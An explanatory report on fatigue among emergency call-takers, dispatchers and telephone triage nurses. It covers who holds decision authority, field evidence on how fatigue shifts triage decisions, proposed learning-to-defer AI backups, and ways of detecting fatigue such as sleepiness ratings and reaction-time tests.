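# Handing decisions from fatigued operators to backup humans or AI in emergency dispatch and telemedicine

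## What authority does a dispatcher or remote clinician hold, and who can take it away?

Emergency dispatch means answering calls for help and sending ambulances, fire crews or police. Telemedicine is medical care at a distance, including telephone triage, in which someone judges by phone how urgently a patient needs care, and from whom. Both services run through the night. A call-taker answers the emergency call, questions the caller and classifies the problem. A dispatcher chooses and sends the crew. Nurses and doctors assess patients they cannot see. All of them are called "operators" here, and each has some decision authority, the power to make decisions that take effect without another person's approval.

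A tired operator keeps that authority unless someone takes it away. Suspension removes some or all of it temporarily, and a backup, either another person or an AI system, decides until the operator gets it back. Supervisors already do this manually. Researchers have proposed automating it and have tried it in simulation.

Fatigue here means a reduced capacity to perform, caused by sleep loss, time of day, long hours or heavy workload. It seems common. APCO International's *Public Safety Telecommunicator Sleep & Health* surveyed 2,627 US call-takers and dispatchers between February and June 2026. Of those who completed the relevant questions, 60% screened as clinically fatigued, and 31% said their workplace had a policy on sleep or naps. Anyone with the link could take part, and tired people may have been more likely to respond, so the 60% could be too high for the workforce as a whole.

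### An emergency call, from answer to dispatch

South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb), which handles 999 ambulance calls in south-east England, has published its rules in unusual detail. Under its *EOC Call Handling Procedure* (2026), the next free call-taker picks up and first establishes the address, which the caller must repeat back in full. The call-taker then asks a few quick questions about the nature of the call, which give it a provisional priority. Next, the call-taker, who is not a clinician, opens NHS Pathways, software that presents questions in order of danger, starting with threats to life. The answers lead to a "disposition", which specifies the level of care the patient needs and how soon.

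The disposition for an ambulance case is one of four categories, or no ambulance at all. Category 1 is a threat to life, with a target average response of seven minutes. Category 2 has a target average of 18 minutes. The targets for Categories 3 and 4 are to reach nine in ten patients within two hours and three hours respectively. A call-taker who picks the wrong answer to one question can therefore lengthen a patient's wait from minutes to hours.

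The dispatcher starts work while the call-taker is still questioning the caller. In Ireland, according to the National Ambulance Service's *Call Taking Address Verification Dispatch*, the call reaches the dispatch desk within 45 seconds. SECAmb's *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026) has the dispatcher assign a crew once the call has a category, or after 240 seconds if it has none. For Category 1 calls, software allocates crews, and the dispatcher reviews and amends the allocations. Until a crew reaches the patient, the dispatcher keeps reviewing the choice and may divert the crew to someone sicker. Meanwhile, the call-taker may still be on the line, talking a bystander through CPR.

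Pulse Today describes a scheme in which control-room clinicians call back some Category 2 patients, around 40% of the category. The clinician can keep the patient's place in the queue, change the priority, or redirect the patient to a GP or an urgent treatment centre.

Large American centres divide the work similarly. In small ones, the same person takes the call and sends the crew, according to Transform911's *911 Professional Career and Supports*. The same chapter cites research that found call-takers in the country's largest centres resolved half of all calls without involving a dispatcher. Call-takers also increasingly decide whether police or a mental health team should go, according to Michigan Public's *Many 911 call centers are understaffed, and the job has gotten harder*.

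### A telemedicine call, from first contact to advice

Suppose a woman with stomach pain rings NHS 111, England's line for urgent but less obviously life-threatening problems, at three in the morning. A call-taker starts the triage and works out whether she needs to speak to a clinician. If she does, the clinician makes a separate assessment and gives the advice. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) reports 18.6 million answered calls for the year. Clinicians assessed 45% of the calls that went through triage and took no part in the rest.

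NHS 111 directs most callers elsewhere for care. The Nuffield Trust's *NHS 111* reports that in January 2025, 39% of dispositions pointed to primary care, 17% to emergency departments and similar services, and 13% to self-care, while 11% resulted in an ambulance being sent. Most of the 111 referrals that SECAmb receives arrive directly in its dispatch software, so a 111 call-taker's classification can lead a different organisation to send an ambulance.

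On Sweden's 1177 line, a single specialist nurse hears the complaint and rates its urgency on a five-point scale, according to *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. A tired 1177 nurse therefore holds authority that England splits between a clinician and a call-taker who uses software.

### Which powers a service could suspend

An operator's authority is really several powers, and a service could remove one and leave the rest.

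Dispatchers have limited power to classify a call. Under the San Mateo County EMS Agency's *Emergency Medical Dispatch Program* (2026), the dispatcher determines the level and type of response using guidelines approved by the agency's medical director. ICEMA, another Californian agency, fixes the minimum response for every code in advance in its *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025). The dispatcher still has to listen to the caller's account and decide which answer on the screen it matches. A fatigued dispatcher can choose the wrong answer, and the software will still compute a valid code from it.

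A dispatcher can send help, but the decision to refuse it usually belongs to someone more senior. At SECAmb, only the centre's manager may decide not to respond to a suspected hoax, and the call-taker must still triage the call as normal. Call-takers can refuse a few narrow kinds of request, such as when a hospital asks for a welfare check on a patient with no confirmed location. Team leaders in the field can override a dispatcher, but SECAmb discourages doing this routinely, wants the reason in the notes, and sends disagreements to a manager for immediate review.

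Giving medical instructions is harder to transfer than either. A SECAmb call-taker can phone a clinician in the room for quick advice, but the clinician may not rule on whether the disposition is correct without having spoken to the patient. If the case needs more than a quick answer, the preferred course is for a clinician to call the patient back and start a new assessment. Any backup would likewise need to repeat at least some of the questions to take over the judgement properly, which takes time.

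Call-takers at SECAmb can also close incidents that need no ambulance, even while they are still being mentored. This is a sensible power to suspend first, because no crew will see the patient and nobody is likely to catch a mistake later. SECAmb already limits it by type of case, requiring a call-taker to get a clinician's advice after reaching a no-ambulance outcome for a child ringing alone.

Many operators have never had the power to override their software. ProQA, a widely used dispatch program, lets a call-taker move a case to a higher level than the one it presents. But Braunschweiger writes in *Green vs. Yellow* that dispatchers in ProQA training classes invariably say no when asked whether their agencies allow this. A centre that forbids overrides has no override right to suspend when a call-taker is tired. Braunschweiger thinks agencies should consider allowing overrides, within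 strict guidelines and with a review of each one. The column gives the example of a caller with a mild headache who says that a medical condition makes him lose consciousness quickly when he gets one. The software would give the headache alone a low code, and only a person would know to raise it.

### Four sources of fatigue, which recover differently

Rest that cures one kind of tiredness can do almost nothing for another, so when someone is fit to resume depends partly on what made them tired.

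Sleep loss builds up with the number of hours missed. Recovery sleep can reverse its effects, according to research summarised in *The impact of alertness vs. fatigue on interrogators in an actigraphic study*. A coffee break cannot replace that sleep. Respondents to APCO International's survey slept 7.5 hours on workdays and 8.8 on days off, which the survey's analysts interpreted as a sign of accumulated sleep debt.

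The body clock makes people sleepy at night however well they slept beforehand. Pooling studies of shift workers, *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* found more sleepiness on night shifts than on day shifts, particularly on the first night of a run. Sleepiness rose until about the seventh hour of a night shift but did not rise during day shifts. This suggests that the body clock and lost sleep affect sleepiness more than hours on duty do, although sleepiness ratings may miss fatigue from sustained work. Fatigue caused by the body clock eases in the morning, and a break at 4 a.m. does not reset the clock.

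Time on task and workload are different too. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects*, written about cancer teams' meetings, notes that even a short task can tire people if it demands enough mental effort, and that pauses help because they let people withdraw from it. An hour of cardiac arrest calls might exhaust a call-taker who slept well, and twenty quiet minutes might help that person recover considerably. Decision fatigue is a separate and more disputed hypothesis that making many decisions in a row pushes people towards easier choices.

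In practice, several sources of fatigue combine. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* describes fatigue at work as an imbalance in which people get too little recovery time for the intensity, length and timing of their work. A supervisor who sees someone struggling at 4 a.m. cannot easily tell which source is causing it.

### The four decisions, at 4 a.m.

An invented 911 centre runs a night shift from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., the hours that the *Schedule* of Grand Traverse County, Michigan, lists for its dispatchers. Ten call-takers are on duty, along with one supervisor and dispatchers at separate desks. At 4 a.m., nine hours into the 12-hour shift, some signal flags one of the call-takers as impaired during a live call. The centre now has four decisions to make.

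1. When to suspend. Some rule or signal, the trigger, has to start it. A false alarm costs the centre a sound call-taker at a bad hour, and a late alarm means that callers have already had a tired person's decisions. The centre must also choose how much to take away: the whole position, or only the power to close cases without a second opinion.
2. Who decides next. The nine colleagues could absorb the calls, at about 11% more work each, but they are awake at the same hour of the same night. The supervisor could take a headset and stop supervising. An AI system would not get sleepy, but it would need to be good enough at this particular decision.
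3. How the case passes over. This is the handoff, and the caller is in mid-sentence. Details get lost even between alert people. In Cleveland in 2014, dispatchers did not pass on to police that 12-year-old Tamir Rice was "probably a juvenile" with a gun that was "probably fake", Michigan Public recounts, and police killed him.
4. When to restore. The call-taker might return after a break, after a nap, or not until the next shift. The time between suspension and the earliest permitted return is the recovery window, and its proper length depends on which source of fatigue was at work.

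Decisions about which powers to suspend, when to suspend them and who takes over depend on each other. Suspending one of an operator's powers requires much less backup than replacing the operator entirely, and a centre with no spare staff will be tempted to set its fatigue threshold so high that no handover ever happens.

### How services do it now

An operator can ask for relief, but under the Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office's *Console Relief Requirements* (2012), a dispatcher may not leave the console until someone takes over or a supervisor gives permission. Telling the colleague at the next desk is not enough, even for a trip to the toilet. The outgoing dispatcher must also brief the incoming one. SECAmb requires a full verbal handover whenever a dispatcher leaves the desk, and offers a checklist of what to cover, from outstanding emergencies to crews overdue for a break. It specifically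 rules out "It's as you see it" as a handover. These rules keep the desk staffed, but they depend on the tired dispatcher asking for relief.

A supervisor can also remove a fatigued operator from duty. In Maryland, the Charles County Department of Emergency Services' *Fitness for Duty* (2019) provides for relieving employees who seem to have worked without adequate rest and show "unsafe motor functions". They return at the supervisor's discretion once deemed fit, so one person judges both when to suspend their authority and when to restore it. The motor-function test suits an ambulance driver better than a call-taker, who may sit still and sound fine while choosing wrong answers. The supervisor may be tired too. In Grand Traverse County, supervisors work from 6 to 6, so at 4 a.m. the person judging fitness would have been on duty for ten hours.

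Otherwise, authority is suspended when the shift ends and the next team takes over. This is the most predictable kind of suspension, but Grand Traverse County warns applicants that it will sometimes order overtime.

SECAmb also has a rule that looks much more like an automatic trigger, though it is based on the call queue rather than fatigue. Team leaders may declare "Emergency Rule" when at least five 999 calls are waiting and the oldest has waited more than two minutes. Call-takers then stop triage after the opening module of questions if it has not produced a disposition. Full triage resumes when at least five call-takers are free. So an ambulance service can use numerical thresholds to narrow what its call-takers do and to widen it again, although here a person still declares the start and the end.

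### The automatic version

The proposed version comes from a branch of machine learning called learning to defer, in which an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human. Older versions assumed the human was equally good all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases the human has decided in a session, then uses that count and the details of each new case to choose who decides it. FALCON is trained on simulated people whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls as the count grows. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses the expert's recent record instead, so the system can keep more cases for itself if the expert's latest answers were wrong.

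Both teams tested their systems on simulated experts, with tasks such as classifying images and reading chest X-rays. These tests cover the first two of the four decisions reasonably well. The third hardly arises, because an X-ray arrives complete and involves no caller. The fourth is mostly missing. Zhang and colleagues treat recovery within a session as negligible and reset the count between sessions, which assumes that every expert has rested in between. The system that Mou and colleagues built can measure an expert's accuracy only on cases the expert receives, so it can't detect recovery in an expert who gets none.

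Handing a tired operator's decisions to an AI system also reverses the usual arrangement between people and AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the human as the safeguard who monitors the system and takes over when it fails. Suspending the operator removes that safeguard just as the AI takes charge, unless another alert person is watching.

No dispatch or telemedicine service is known to automate the whole process, from detecting fatigue to suspending the operator, bringing in backup, handing over the work and restoring the operator's authority. The supervisor therefore decides what to do about the call-taker flagged at 4 a.m. Some parts of the process are in use or on order. NHS England's *Call Triage and Dispatch* (2024), a specification for software suppliers, includes automatic dispatch of ambulances by priority, and SECAmb's dispatchers already check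 allocations made by software. But *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes the integration of AI into emergency medical services as limited.

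## How much does fatigue change dispatch and telephone triage decisions?

Fatigue probably changes dispatch and telephone triage decisions by a few percentage points at most during an ordinary day shift. This estimate may not hold at 4 a.m., and it comes mainly from telephone nurses, whose decisions researchers have studied much more closely than those of ambulance dispatchers.

Most of the evidence comes from two field studies that tested the disputed hypothesis of decision fatigue, and their results conflict. Nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 helpline referred more callers for urgent care the longer they had gone without a break. On Sweden's 1177 line, nurses made much the same decisions whether they were fresh or had been taking calls for hours.

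The best-known evidence for that idea comes from parole judges. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the judges released about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Later analyses suggested that the order of the cases explained some or all of this pattern. Case order is much less of a problem on a helpline, because a nurse cannot choose who rings next.

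### Scotland: more referrals before a break

Allan and colleagues analysed calls that 150 NHS 24 nurses took over two shifts each between 2008 and 2010. Software suggested questions, but the nurse made the final decision. The researchers classed a decision as conservative if it sent the caller to another health professional urgently, within 12 hours. This is usually the safest choice for the patient and the easiest for the nurse, who doesn't have to explain self-care and can leave any remaining doubt for someone else to resolve. Of 3,948 decisions, 77.9% were conservative. Most of these sent the caller to a GP, and 390 sent an ambulance.

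The researchers counted any gap of at least 15 minutes between calls as a break. They estimated how the odds of a conservative decision changed the longer a nurse worked without one, adjusting for the hour of the day, the size of the call centre and which of the two shifts it was. The odds rose by 5.5% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 8.8%) with each further call since the last break, and by 20.5% with each further hour. The study's headline increase of 49% is the hourly increase compounded over the average of 2.14 hours that nurses worked between breaks (1.205 to the power of 2.14 is about 1.49).

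A 49% increase in the odds of an urgent referral means a much smaller increase in its probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the average decision in this study, they were 0.779 / 0.221, or about 3.5. Four more calls, each raising the odds by 5.5%, multiply them by 1.055⁴, or about 1.24. That gives odds of about 4.4 and a probability of about 81%, so a 24% increase in odds can mean three or four extra referrals per hundred callers. This illustration starts from the overall average, not any real nurse's rate. For the full 49%, the probability in the study's model rises from 75.4% just after a break to 82.0% just before the next one. About one caller in 15 would get an urgent referral at the end of the stretch but not at the beginning.

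Neither time since the start of the shift nor the total number of calls made a detectable difference to nurses' decisions. If the pattern is real, a nurse in the seventh hour of a shift who has just had a break decides much like one who has just arrived. Allan and colleagues concluded that frequent short breaks would help more than shorter shifts. They couldn't tell whether the breaks restored some mental resource or just the motivation to keep trying.

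They also had no record of what callers said, so they could not judge whether the extra referrals were mistakes. Something other than fatigue could explain the referrals. When NHS 24 was busy, it queued less urgent callers for nurses to ring back later. The analysis left out these call-backs because nurses knew in advance that they were unlikely to be urgent. Nurses are also likely to go longest without a 15-minute gap during busy spells, so the incoming calls at the end of a long stretch may have been more serious, on average, than those after a lull. Adjusting for the hour of the day accounts for predictable rushes, but not for unexpected ones.

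### Sweden: no clear difference

David Andersson, Malou Lindberg and colleagues designed *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* partly as a response to studies like this one. They objected that researchers could find some pattern over time in a large set of records and decide afterwards that fatigue predicted it. So they wrote a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers have the data. They used 203,100 earlier calls to work out which comparisons were fair, set their rules, and only then obtained 231,076 new calls handled by 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

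They reasoned that thinking is harder when someone is tired, so a tired nurse would gather less information and rely more on habit. They measured whether nurses chose their personal default, the urgency rating each nurse gave most often for that type of complaint. They also measured the rating itself, on a scale from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). They expected ratings to rise with fatigue because a high rating is a safe way to avoid asking further questions.

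The main tests used small parts of the data, where the comparison was cleanest. On weekday afternoons, the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, and nurses from both took calls from the same queue roughly at random. The morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Across 9,648 calls, the morning nurses rated urgency 0.07 of a step higher. Their odds of choosing their default were 7% higher, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher.

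The other comparison covered 4,940 calls around breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only intense stretches, with at least five calls on each side of the break and no more than five minutes between calls. The estimates were in the opposite direction to the hypothesis, with nurses giving slightly lower ratings and choosing their defaults slightly less often before a break than after it.

Andersson and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

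Those Bayes factors are weaker evidence for "no effect" than they appear. A Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes expected under the alternative hypothesis, and this analysis included implausibly large ones. Its prior for the effect had a standard deviation of 10, on an urgency scale with a range of 4. With a prior that wide, the Bayes factor strongly favours "no effect" whenever the real effect is small. If the researchers had expected an effect of about a tenth of a step, their afternoon result for urgency would have slightly favoured a fatigue effect, but too weakly to settle the question.

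The intervals are a better guide, and they allow for an increase of up to about 0.15 of a step in the afternoon comparison and about 0.03 of a step before breaks. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on urgency ratings, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect at all.

### Why the two studies might disagree

The Swedish and Scottish studies conflict less than they first appear to, because neither found an effect of hours on shift. The Swedish study tested this in its afternoon comparison, but by mid-afternoon its morning nurses had probably had lunch and perhaps a shorter break. Neither study gives a service reason to suspend a triage nurse merely for being six or seven hours into a day shift.

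The real disagreement is about breaks, and part of it may come from how the two teams compared calls. The Scottish figure of 49% compares the first call after a break with the last call before the next one. The Swedish test averages over at least five calls on each side of a break. Some of the calls it counts as "before the break" could be only the first or second since the previous break, and including them would make a real effect look smaller. Both teams also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so they could have mistaken other time for rest, such as paperwork in Sweden or waiting at the desk for a call in Scotland.

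The work differed too. Scottish calls lasted 15 minutes on average, while half of the Swedish calls lasted less than seven. Scottish nurses referred nearly eight in ten callers urgently, so referral was already routine there. In Sweden, 16% of rated calls got the highest urgency and 32% got the lowest. Tired nurses may drift towards referral only where it is already routine, but it is easy to invent such an explanation for almost any pair of results.

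The Swedish study deserves more weight because its researchers committed to their tests in advance and could compare nurses who were drawing calls from the same queue at the same time. But it doesn't show that tired nurses are safe, since neither team measured harm to patients, how tired the nurses were, or how they had slept. The Swedish study also deliberately compared calls close together in time, which makes sense for testing decision fatigue but cancels out most of the effect of the body clock. A supervisor therefore can't learn much from it about someone who slept four hours and is now working through the night.

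Time of day alone can't show whether nurses are fatigued. In the Swedish records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think something other than fatigue probably explains the rise, such as a different mix of callers once local surgeries have closed. A service that based a fatigue alarm on raw urgency ratings would be likely to suspend staff simply because they were working in the evening.

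### The evidence on dispatchers

Dispatchers sleep badly, at least where researchers have asked. Giaume, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *112 What's your emergency?*, surveyed 109 of the 150 dispatchers at the Paris Fire Brigade's emergency call centre. By the usual cut-offs on a sleepiness questionnaire, 39% might have had excessive daytime sleepiness and another 10% clearly did. The results table puts 49% in the severe insomnia group. The abstract gives 59%, which can't be right because the other two groups make up 51%. All the respondents were former firefighters and nearly all were men, so the figures may not apply to other centres. More importantly, nobody compared the answers with the dispatchers' decisions, so we can't tell whether sleepy dispatchers made more mistakes or worked harder and made the same number.

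The one study of London dispatchers' performance by shift found no difference. Barron (2013), in *MORNING DOVE OR NIGHT OWL*, describes how reviewers checked 1,373 emergency calls to the London Ambulance Service from summer 2006 for compliance with its scripted triage protocol. Compliance was equally high from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. The researchers suggested that a protocol helps protect people from mistakes when they aren't at their best. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group working without a protocol, and Barron's account appeared in the magazine of the organisation behind the protocol. Following a script is also only part of judging a call well.

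Cape Town offers a rough check, because its call-takers had no such protocol. In *Pre-hospital over-triage and potential contributing factors in Cape Town, South Africa*, McAlpine, Hodkinson and Fleming (2020) compared 4,619 urgent ambulance dispatches from August 2017 with the crews' assessments of the patients. Crews found that 58.0% of urgent dispatches on the day shift and 59.1% on the night shift went to patients who did not need an urgent ambulance. So the lack of a day–night gap in London may have little to do with the script. However, the Cape Town sample included only calls that received an urgent ambulance, so it would have missed any cases where tired call-takers sent slower ambulances to very sick people.

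Cardiac arrest seems like a better test, because recognising it quickly matters so much and the patient's outcome is on record. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Temporal Difference on Clinical Outcomes of Patients*, studied 842 arrests in Chiayi City, Taiwan. Dispatchers recognised arrests faster between midnight and 8 a.m. than at other times, the opposite of what you would expect if they were fatigued. Yet under 1% of the night patients survived to leave hospital, compared with 6.7% of the daytime patients.

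The night dispatchers don't deserve blame for that gap, or much credit for their speed. Fewer people saw the night arrests happen, and ambulances took longer to arrive. More of the night patients were in clinics and nursing homes, where staff may describe an arrest more clearly than a frightened relative would. *Outcomes and modifiable resuscitative characteristics amongst pan-Asian out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* also reports differences between day and night patients, in a much larger set of 55,881 cases. Night patients were less likely to have a witness and less likely to have a heart rhythm that responds to an electric shock. Both differences make survival less likely even before a dispatcher answers the call.

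The closest detailed data on how fatigue builds up during a shift come from ambulance and fire crews, whose work is physically different from dispatch. Patterson, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Sleep, Fatigue, and Difficulty with Concentration*, sent text messages to 388 American crew members every four hours during their shifts. Just over half of the shifts began after six hours of sleep or less. Fatigue, sleepiness and trouble concentrating were worst at 3 or 4 a.m. on 24-hour shifts. On 12-hour shifts, which are more like a dispatcher's, night crews reported more trouble concentrating than day crews did, both during the shift and at the end of it. These results are self-reports, not measured errors, but they suggest that a daytime study of nurses is a poor guide to the hours that worry supervisors most.

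### Do tired operators send too much help or too little?

Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, and under-triage means rating it as less urgent. Suspending a tired operator would save ambulances and appointments if they over-triage, but might save a life if they under-triage.

The Scottish helpline study points towards over-triage, if the extra referrals were unnecessary. Maier, Lawrie and colleagues (2025), in *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*, also interviewed ten GPs and nurse practitioners in Scotland, several of whom said they escalated more cases or prescribed more readily late in a shift. One nurse practitioner began to "see zebras", medical slang for unlikely diagnoses. Two of the ten said their decisions stayed the same, and one GP described trying harder as they tired, which could help to explain why field studies find so little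 effect. Some also found it harder to admit patients to hospital late in a shift, when beds were scarce, which works against over-triage. Allan was part of this research team too, so the interviews are not entirely independent evidence.

Evidence from night-time calls points more towards under-triage. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 callers to England's NHS 111 line whom a clinician assessed after the initial call-taker. They counted a case as potential under-triage if the clinician decided it could wait more than six hours but the patient was admitted to hospital within 24 hours. About 1.5% of cases met this definition. The odds were 71% higher for calls between midnight and 6 a.m. than for afternoon calls.

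Fatigue is one possible reason, but it doesn't fit the details especially well. The odds were also 39% higher between 6 a.m. and noon, when many clinicians would presumably have been fresh. The study's other measure counted patients who turned out to need immediate or very urgent care when they reached an emergency department. On that measure, the night-time increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. The six-hour cut-off may cause some of the pattern. A clinician who decides at 1 a.m. that a patient should see a GP when the surgery opens has chosen a wait of more than six hours, which may be good advice.

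Calls lasting less than five minutes also had 66% higher odds of potential under-triage on the hospital-admission measure than calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Clinicians might cut questions short because they are tired, but also because they are rushed or overconfident.

*Nurse telephone triage in out-of-hours GP practice* (Moll van Charante, ter Riet and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,421 first calls to an out-of-hours service in IJmuiden, the Netherlands. Nurses handled 45% of night calls by giving advice alone, compared with 23% by day and 24% in the evening. Of the patients who got only advice at night, 43% went back to a GP about the same problem within two weeks, compared with about 30% of the others. *Telephone counselling by nurses in Norwegian primary care out-of-hours services* also reports that nurses tended to settle more calls by advice at night.

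Staffing, rather than tired nurses dismissing patients, may explain this. The Dutch service had two GPs on duty until 11 p.m. and only one after that, which gave nurses a good reason to handle more calls alone. Patients who had spoken to a GP at night were also more likely to return than those who had done so earlier, so the increase in returns was not specific to nurses' decisions. When patients who had received only a nurse's advice did go back, GPs rarely sent them on to hospital. The study also included only eight nurses.

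These findings can be reconciled if fatigue pushes people towards the easiest option, which differs between services. On the Scottish helpline, referring a caller removed the doubt, while in IJmuiden at 3 a.m. it added to the work of the only GP on call. This explanation seems quite likely to be right, but it is very hard to disprove because it can account for both more referrals and fewer. A service would have to find out whether its own operators refer more or fewer callers when tired.

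The best way to measure triage errors is to have experts listen to recorded calls. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a panel of 24 doctors assessed 1,294 Danish calls and judged that GPs had under-triaged 7.3% of theirs in a clinically relevant way, compared with 3.7% for nurses using decision software. But the nurses had over-triaged 9.1% of their calls. These differences between professions are as large as most of the proposed effects of fatigue.

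Differences between individuals can be larger still. In the English data, the odds of potential under-triage on the hospital-admission measure varied about 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians, after adjustment for the kinds of calls they took. In IJmuiden, individual nurses closed between 15.5% and 39.4% of their calls with advice alone. A service may reduce errors more by training or supervising its outliers than by suspending tired staff.

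The benefit of a single suspension also looks small. If fatigue caused the whole night-time increase in the English study, 71% higher odds would raise the average rate of potential under-triage from 1.5% to about 2.5%, or one extra case per hundred calls. Suspending a clinician for ten calls would then prevent a tenth of a case on average, and only if the hour didn't affect the backup at all. The Scottish figures are larger, at about two-thirds of an extra urgent referral per ten calls at the end of a long stretch, but an extra referral usually just leads to an unneeded GP appointment. These are averages, and a few operators on a few nights are surely much worse, so the case for suspension depends on being able to identify them.

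Which power to remove from tired operators also depends on whether they under-triage or over-triage. If they under-triage, requiring a second opinion before they close a case would catch the dangerous mistakes and still let them send help. If they over-triage, the same rule could make matters worse, because an operator already inclined to refer everyone would find it even harder to do anything else.

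## How can a service tell that an operator is too tired to decide?

None of the usual signals can reliably show, on its own, that a particular operator is too tired to decide. Several can show that a group is more tired at 4 a.m. than at noon, which is much easier. Most of the testing was done in air ambulances, mines and trains rather than dispatch rooms. Researchers usually checked whether a score changed with lost sleep or the time of day, but seldom whether people with bad scores made worse decisions, which a service would want to know before suspending anyone.

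### Hours on duty and hours of sleep

The simplest trigger is a count of hours on duty. It needs no equipment, and an operator can't fake it. It seems a poor guide during the day, since neither the Scottish nor the Swedish nurses made noticeably different decisions late in a shift, but it may work better at night. In *Predicting Fatigue of Haul Truck Operators Using Reaction Time*, Talebi, Rogers and Drews (2026) gave 46 truck drivers at three mines smartwatches that tested their reactions during real shifts. Reaction times showed no clear trend on day shifts, but on night shifts they lengthened after the fifth hour and were longest around the ninth.

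In the invented 911 centre, all ten night-shift call-takers reach nine hours on duty at 4 a.m., so a nine-hour rule would flag them all at once, including everyone who might take over from the others. Hours on duty can help a service schedule breaks, but they don't show which call-takers it should suspend.

Models that predict alertness also account for each person's recent sleep. They usually combine a pressure to sleep, which rises while someone is awake and falls during sleep, with a daily rhythm that reaches its low point in the early morning. From these they predict alertness for each hour of the shift. Suppose two call-takers start at 7 p.m., but one got up at 10 a.m. and the other at 4 p.m. At 4 a.m. both have worked nine hours, but the first has been awake for 18 hours and the second for 12. Talebi and colleagues cite experiments in which 17 to 19 hours awake impaired performance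 about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.05%.

Even so, hours of sleep don't predict performance very well. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, compared air-ambulance staff's reported sleep with their results on a reaction test at the start of a shift. Those who had slept less than four hours failed 4.5% of their tests, three times the rate after seven to nine hours of sleep. Suspending everyone who had slept less than four hours would therefore remove about 21 people who could pass the test for each one who couldn't. Passing a three-minute test doesn't prove that someone can triage safely all night, so some of those 21 might still need rest.

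### Asking the operator

Asking operators to rate their own sleepiness is easy, and they know things that no sensor can measure. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a common way to do this, runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("extremely sleepy"). Waymo, the self-driving car company, has people behind the wheel of some test cars to take over if needed. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) recommends that these people rate themselves regularly and consider a break at 6 ("some signs of sleepiness").

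*Mobile phone text messaging intervention to improve alertness and reduce sleepiness* (Patterson, Moore and colleagues, 2014) sets out the plan for SleepTrackTXT, a randomised trial that texted emergency medical staff about their fatigue. An automated system asked participants to rate their sleepiness, fatigue and difficulty concentrating at the start of each shift, every four hours during it and at the end. One group got only these questions. If people in the other group reported high sleepiness or fatigue, the system also warned them about the risk of injury and suggested a short nap, caffeine, exercise or a chat with their partner on duty.

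*Real-time fatigue reduction in emergency care clinicians* (Patterson, Buysse and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of 100 emergency clinicians, who answered 88% of 40,947 messages over 90 days. On 12-hour shifts, the group that received suggestions reported less fatigue and sleepiness at four hours, at eight hours and at the end of the shift. This is encouraging, but participants rated themselves, and people who have just had advice on staying awake may rate themselves as more alert. The trial didn't measure whether they made fewer mistakes. *Fatigue mitigation with SleepTrackTXT2 in air medical emergency care systems* (Patterson, Moore and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan for a second trial, including reaction tests for 20 participants to compare with their ratings.

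Patterson and colleagues got replies to 65% of their messages in the larger text-message study of ambulance and fire crews. A service can't assume that people who don't reply are alert, because they may be the busiest or the sleepiest.

Even honest answers can be wrong because, as Favaro and colleagues note, vigilance can fall well before a person feels or looks sleepy. The truck drivers' average rating was worst at around 1 a.m., at about 3.9 on a ten-point version of the scale, where 4 means "rather alert". Their reactions were slowest later, between 2 and 5 a.m.

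### Reaction-time tests

The best-known objective test is the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). The air-ambulance staff took a three-minute version on a tablet, tapping the screen each time a number appeared, at unpredictable intervals. Their score was the number of lapses (responses slower than 355 milliseconds) plus false starts, and 12 or more was a fail. Mollicone and colleagues say that scores of 8 to 11 are typical of night duty, more than 16 hours awake, or a blood alcohol level of about 0.04%.

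Staff at PHI Health, an American air-ambulance company, took 95,493 tests between January 2019 and August 2020 and failed 2.1% of them. The failure rate was 2.8% between midnight and 6 a.m. and 2.1% at other times. Pilots failed least often, at 0.8%, and staff in the operational control centre failed most often, at 4.2%. The control-centre staff, who typically worked 12-hour shifts, are probably the closest match to dispatchers. But the data didn't include age, which affects reaction times, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference between jobs.

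These results suggest that the test measures something related to fatigue. They don't show that a call-taker who fails it will misjudge a caller, because nobody compared the scores with errors at work. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Five of the nine worked for the company that makes the test, and the other four worked for PHI Health.

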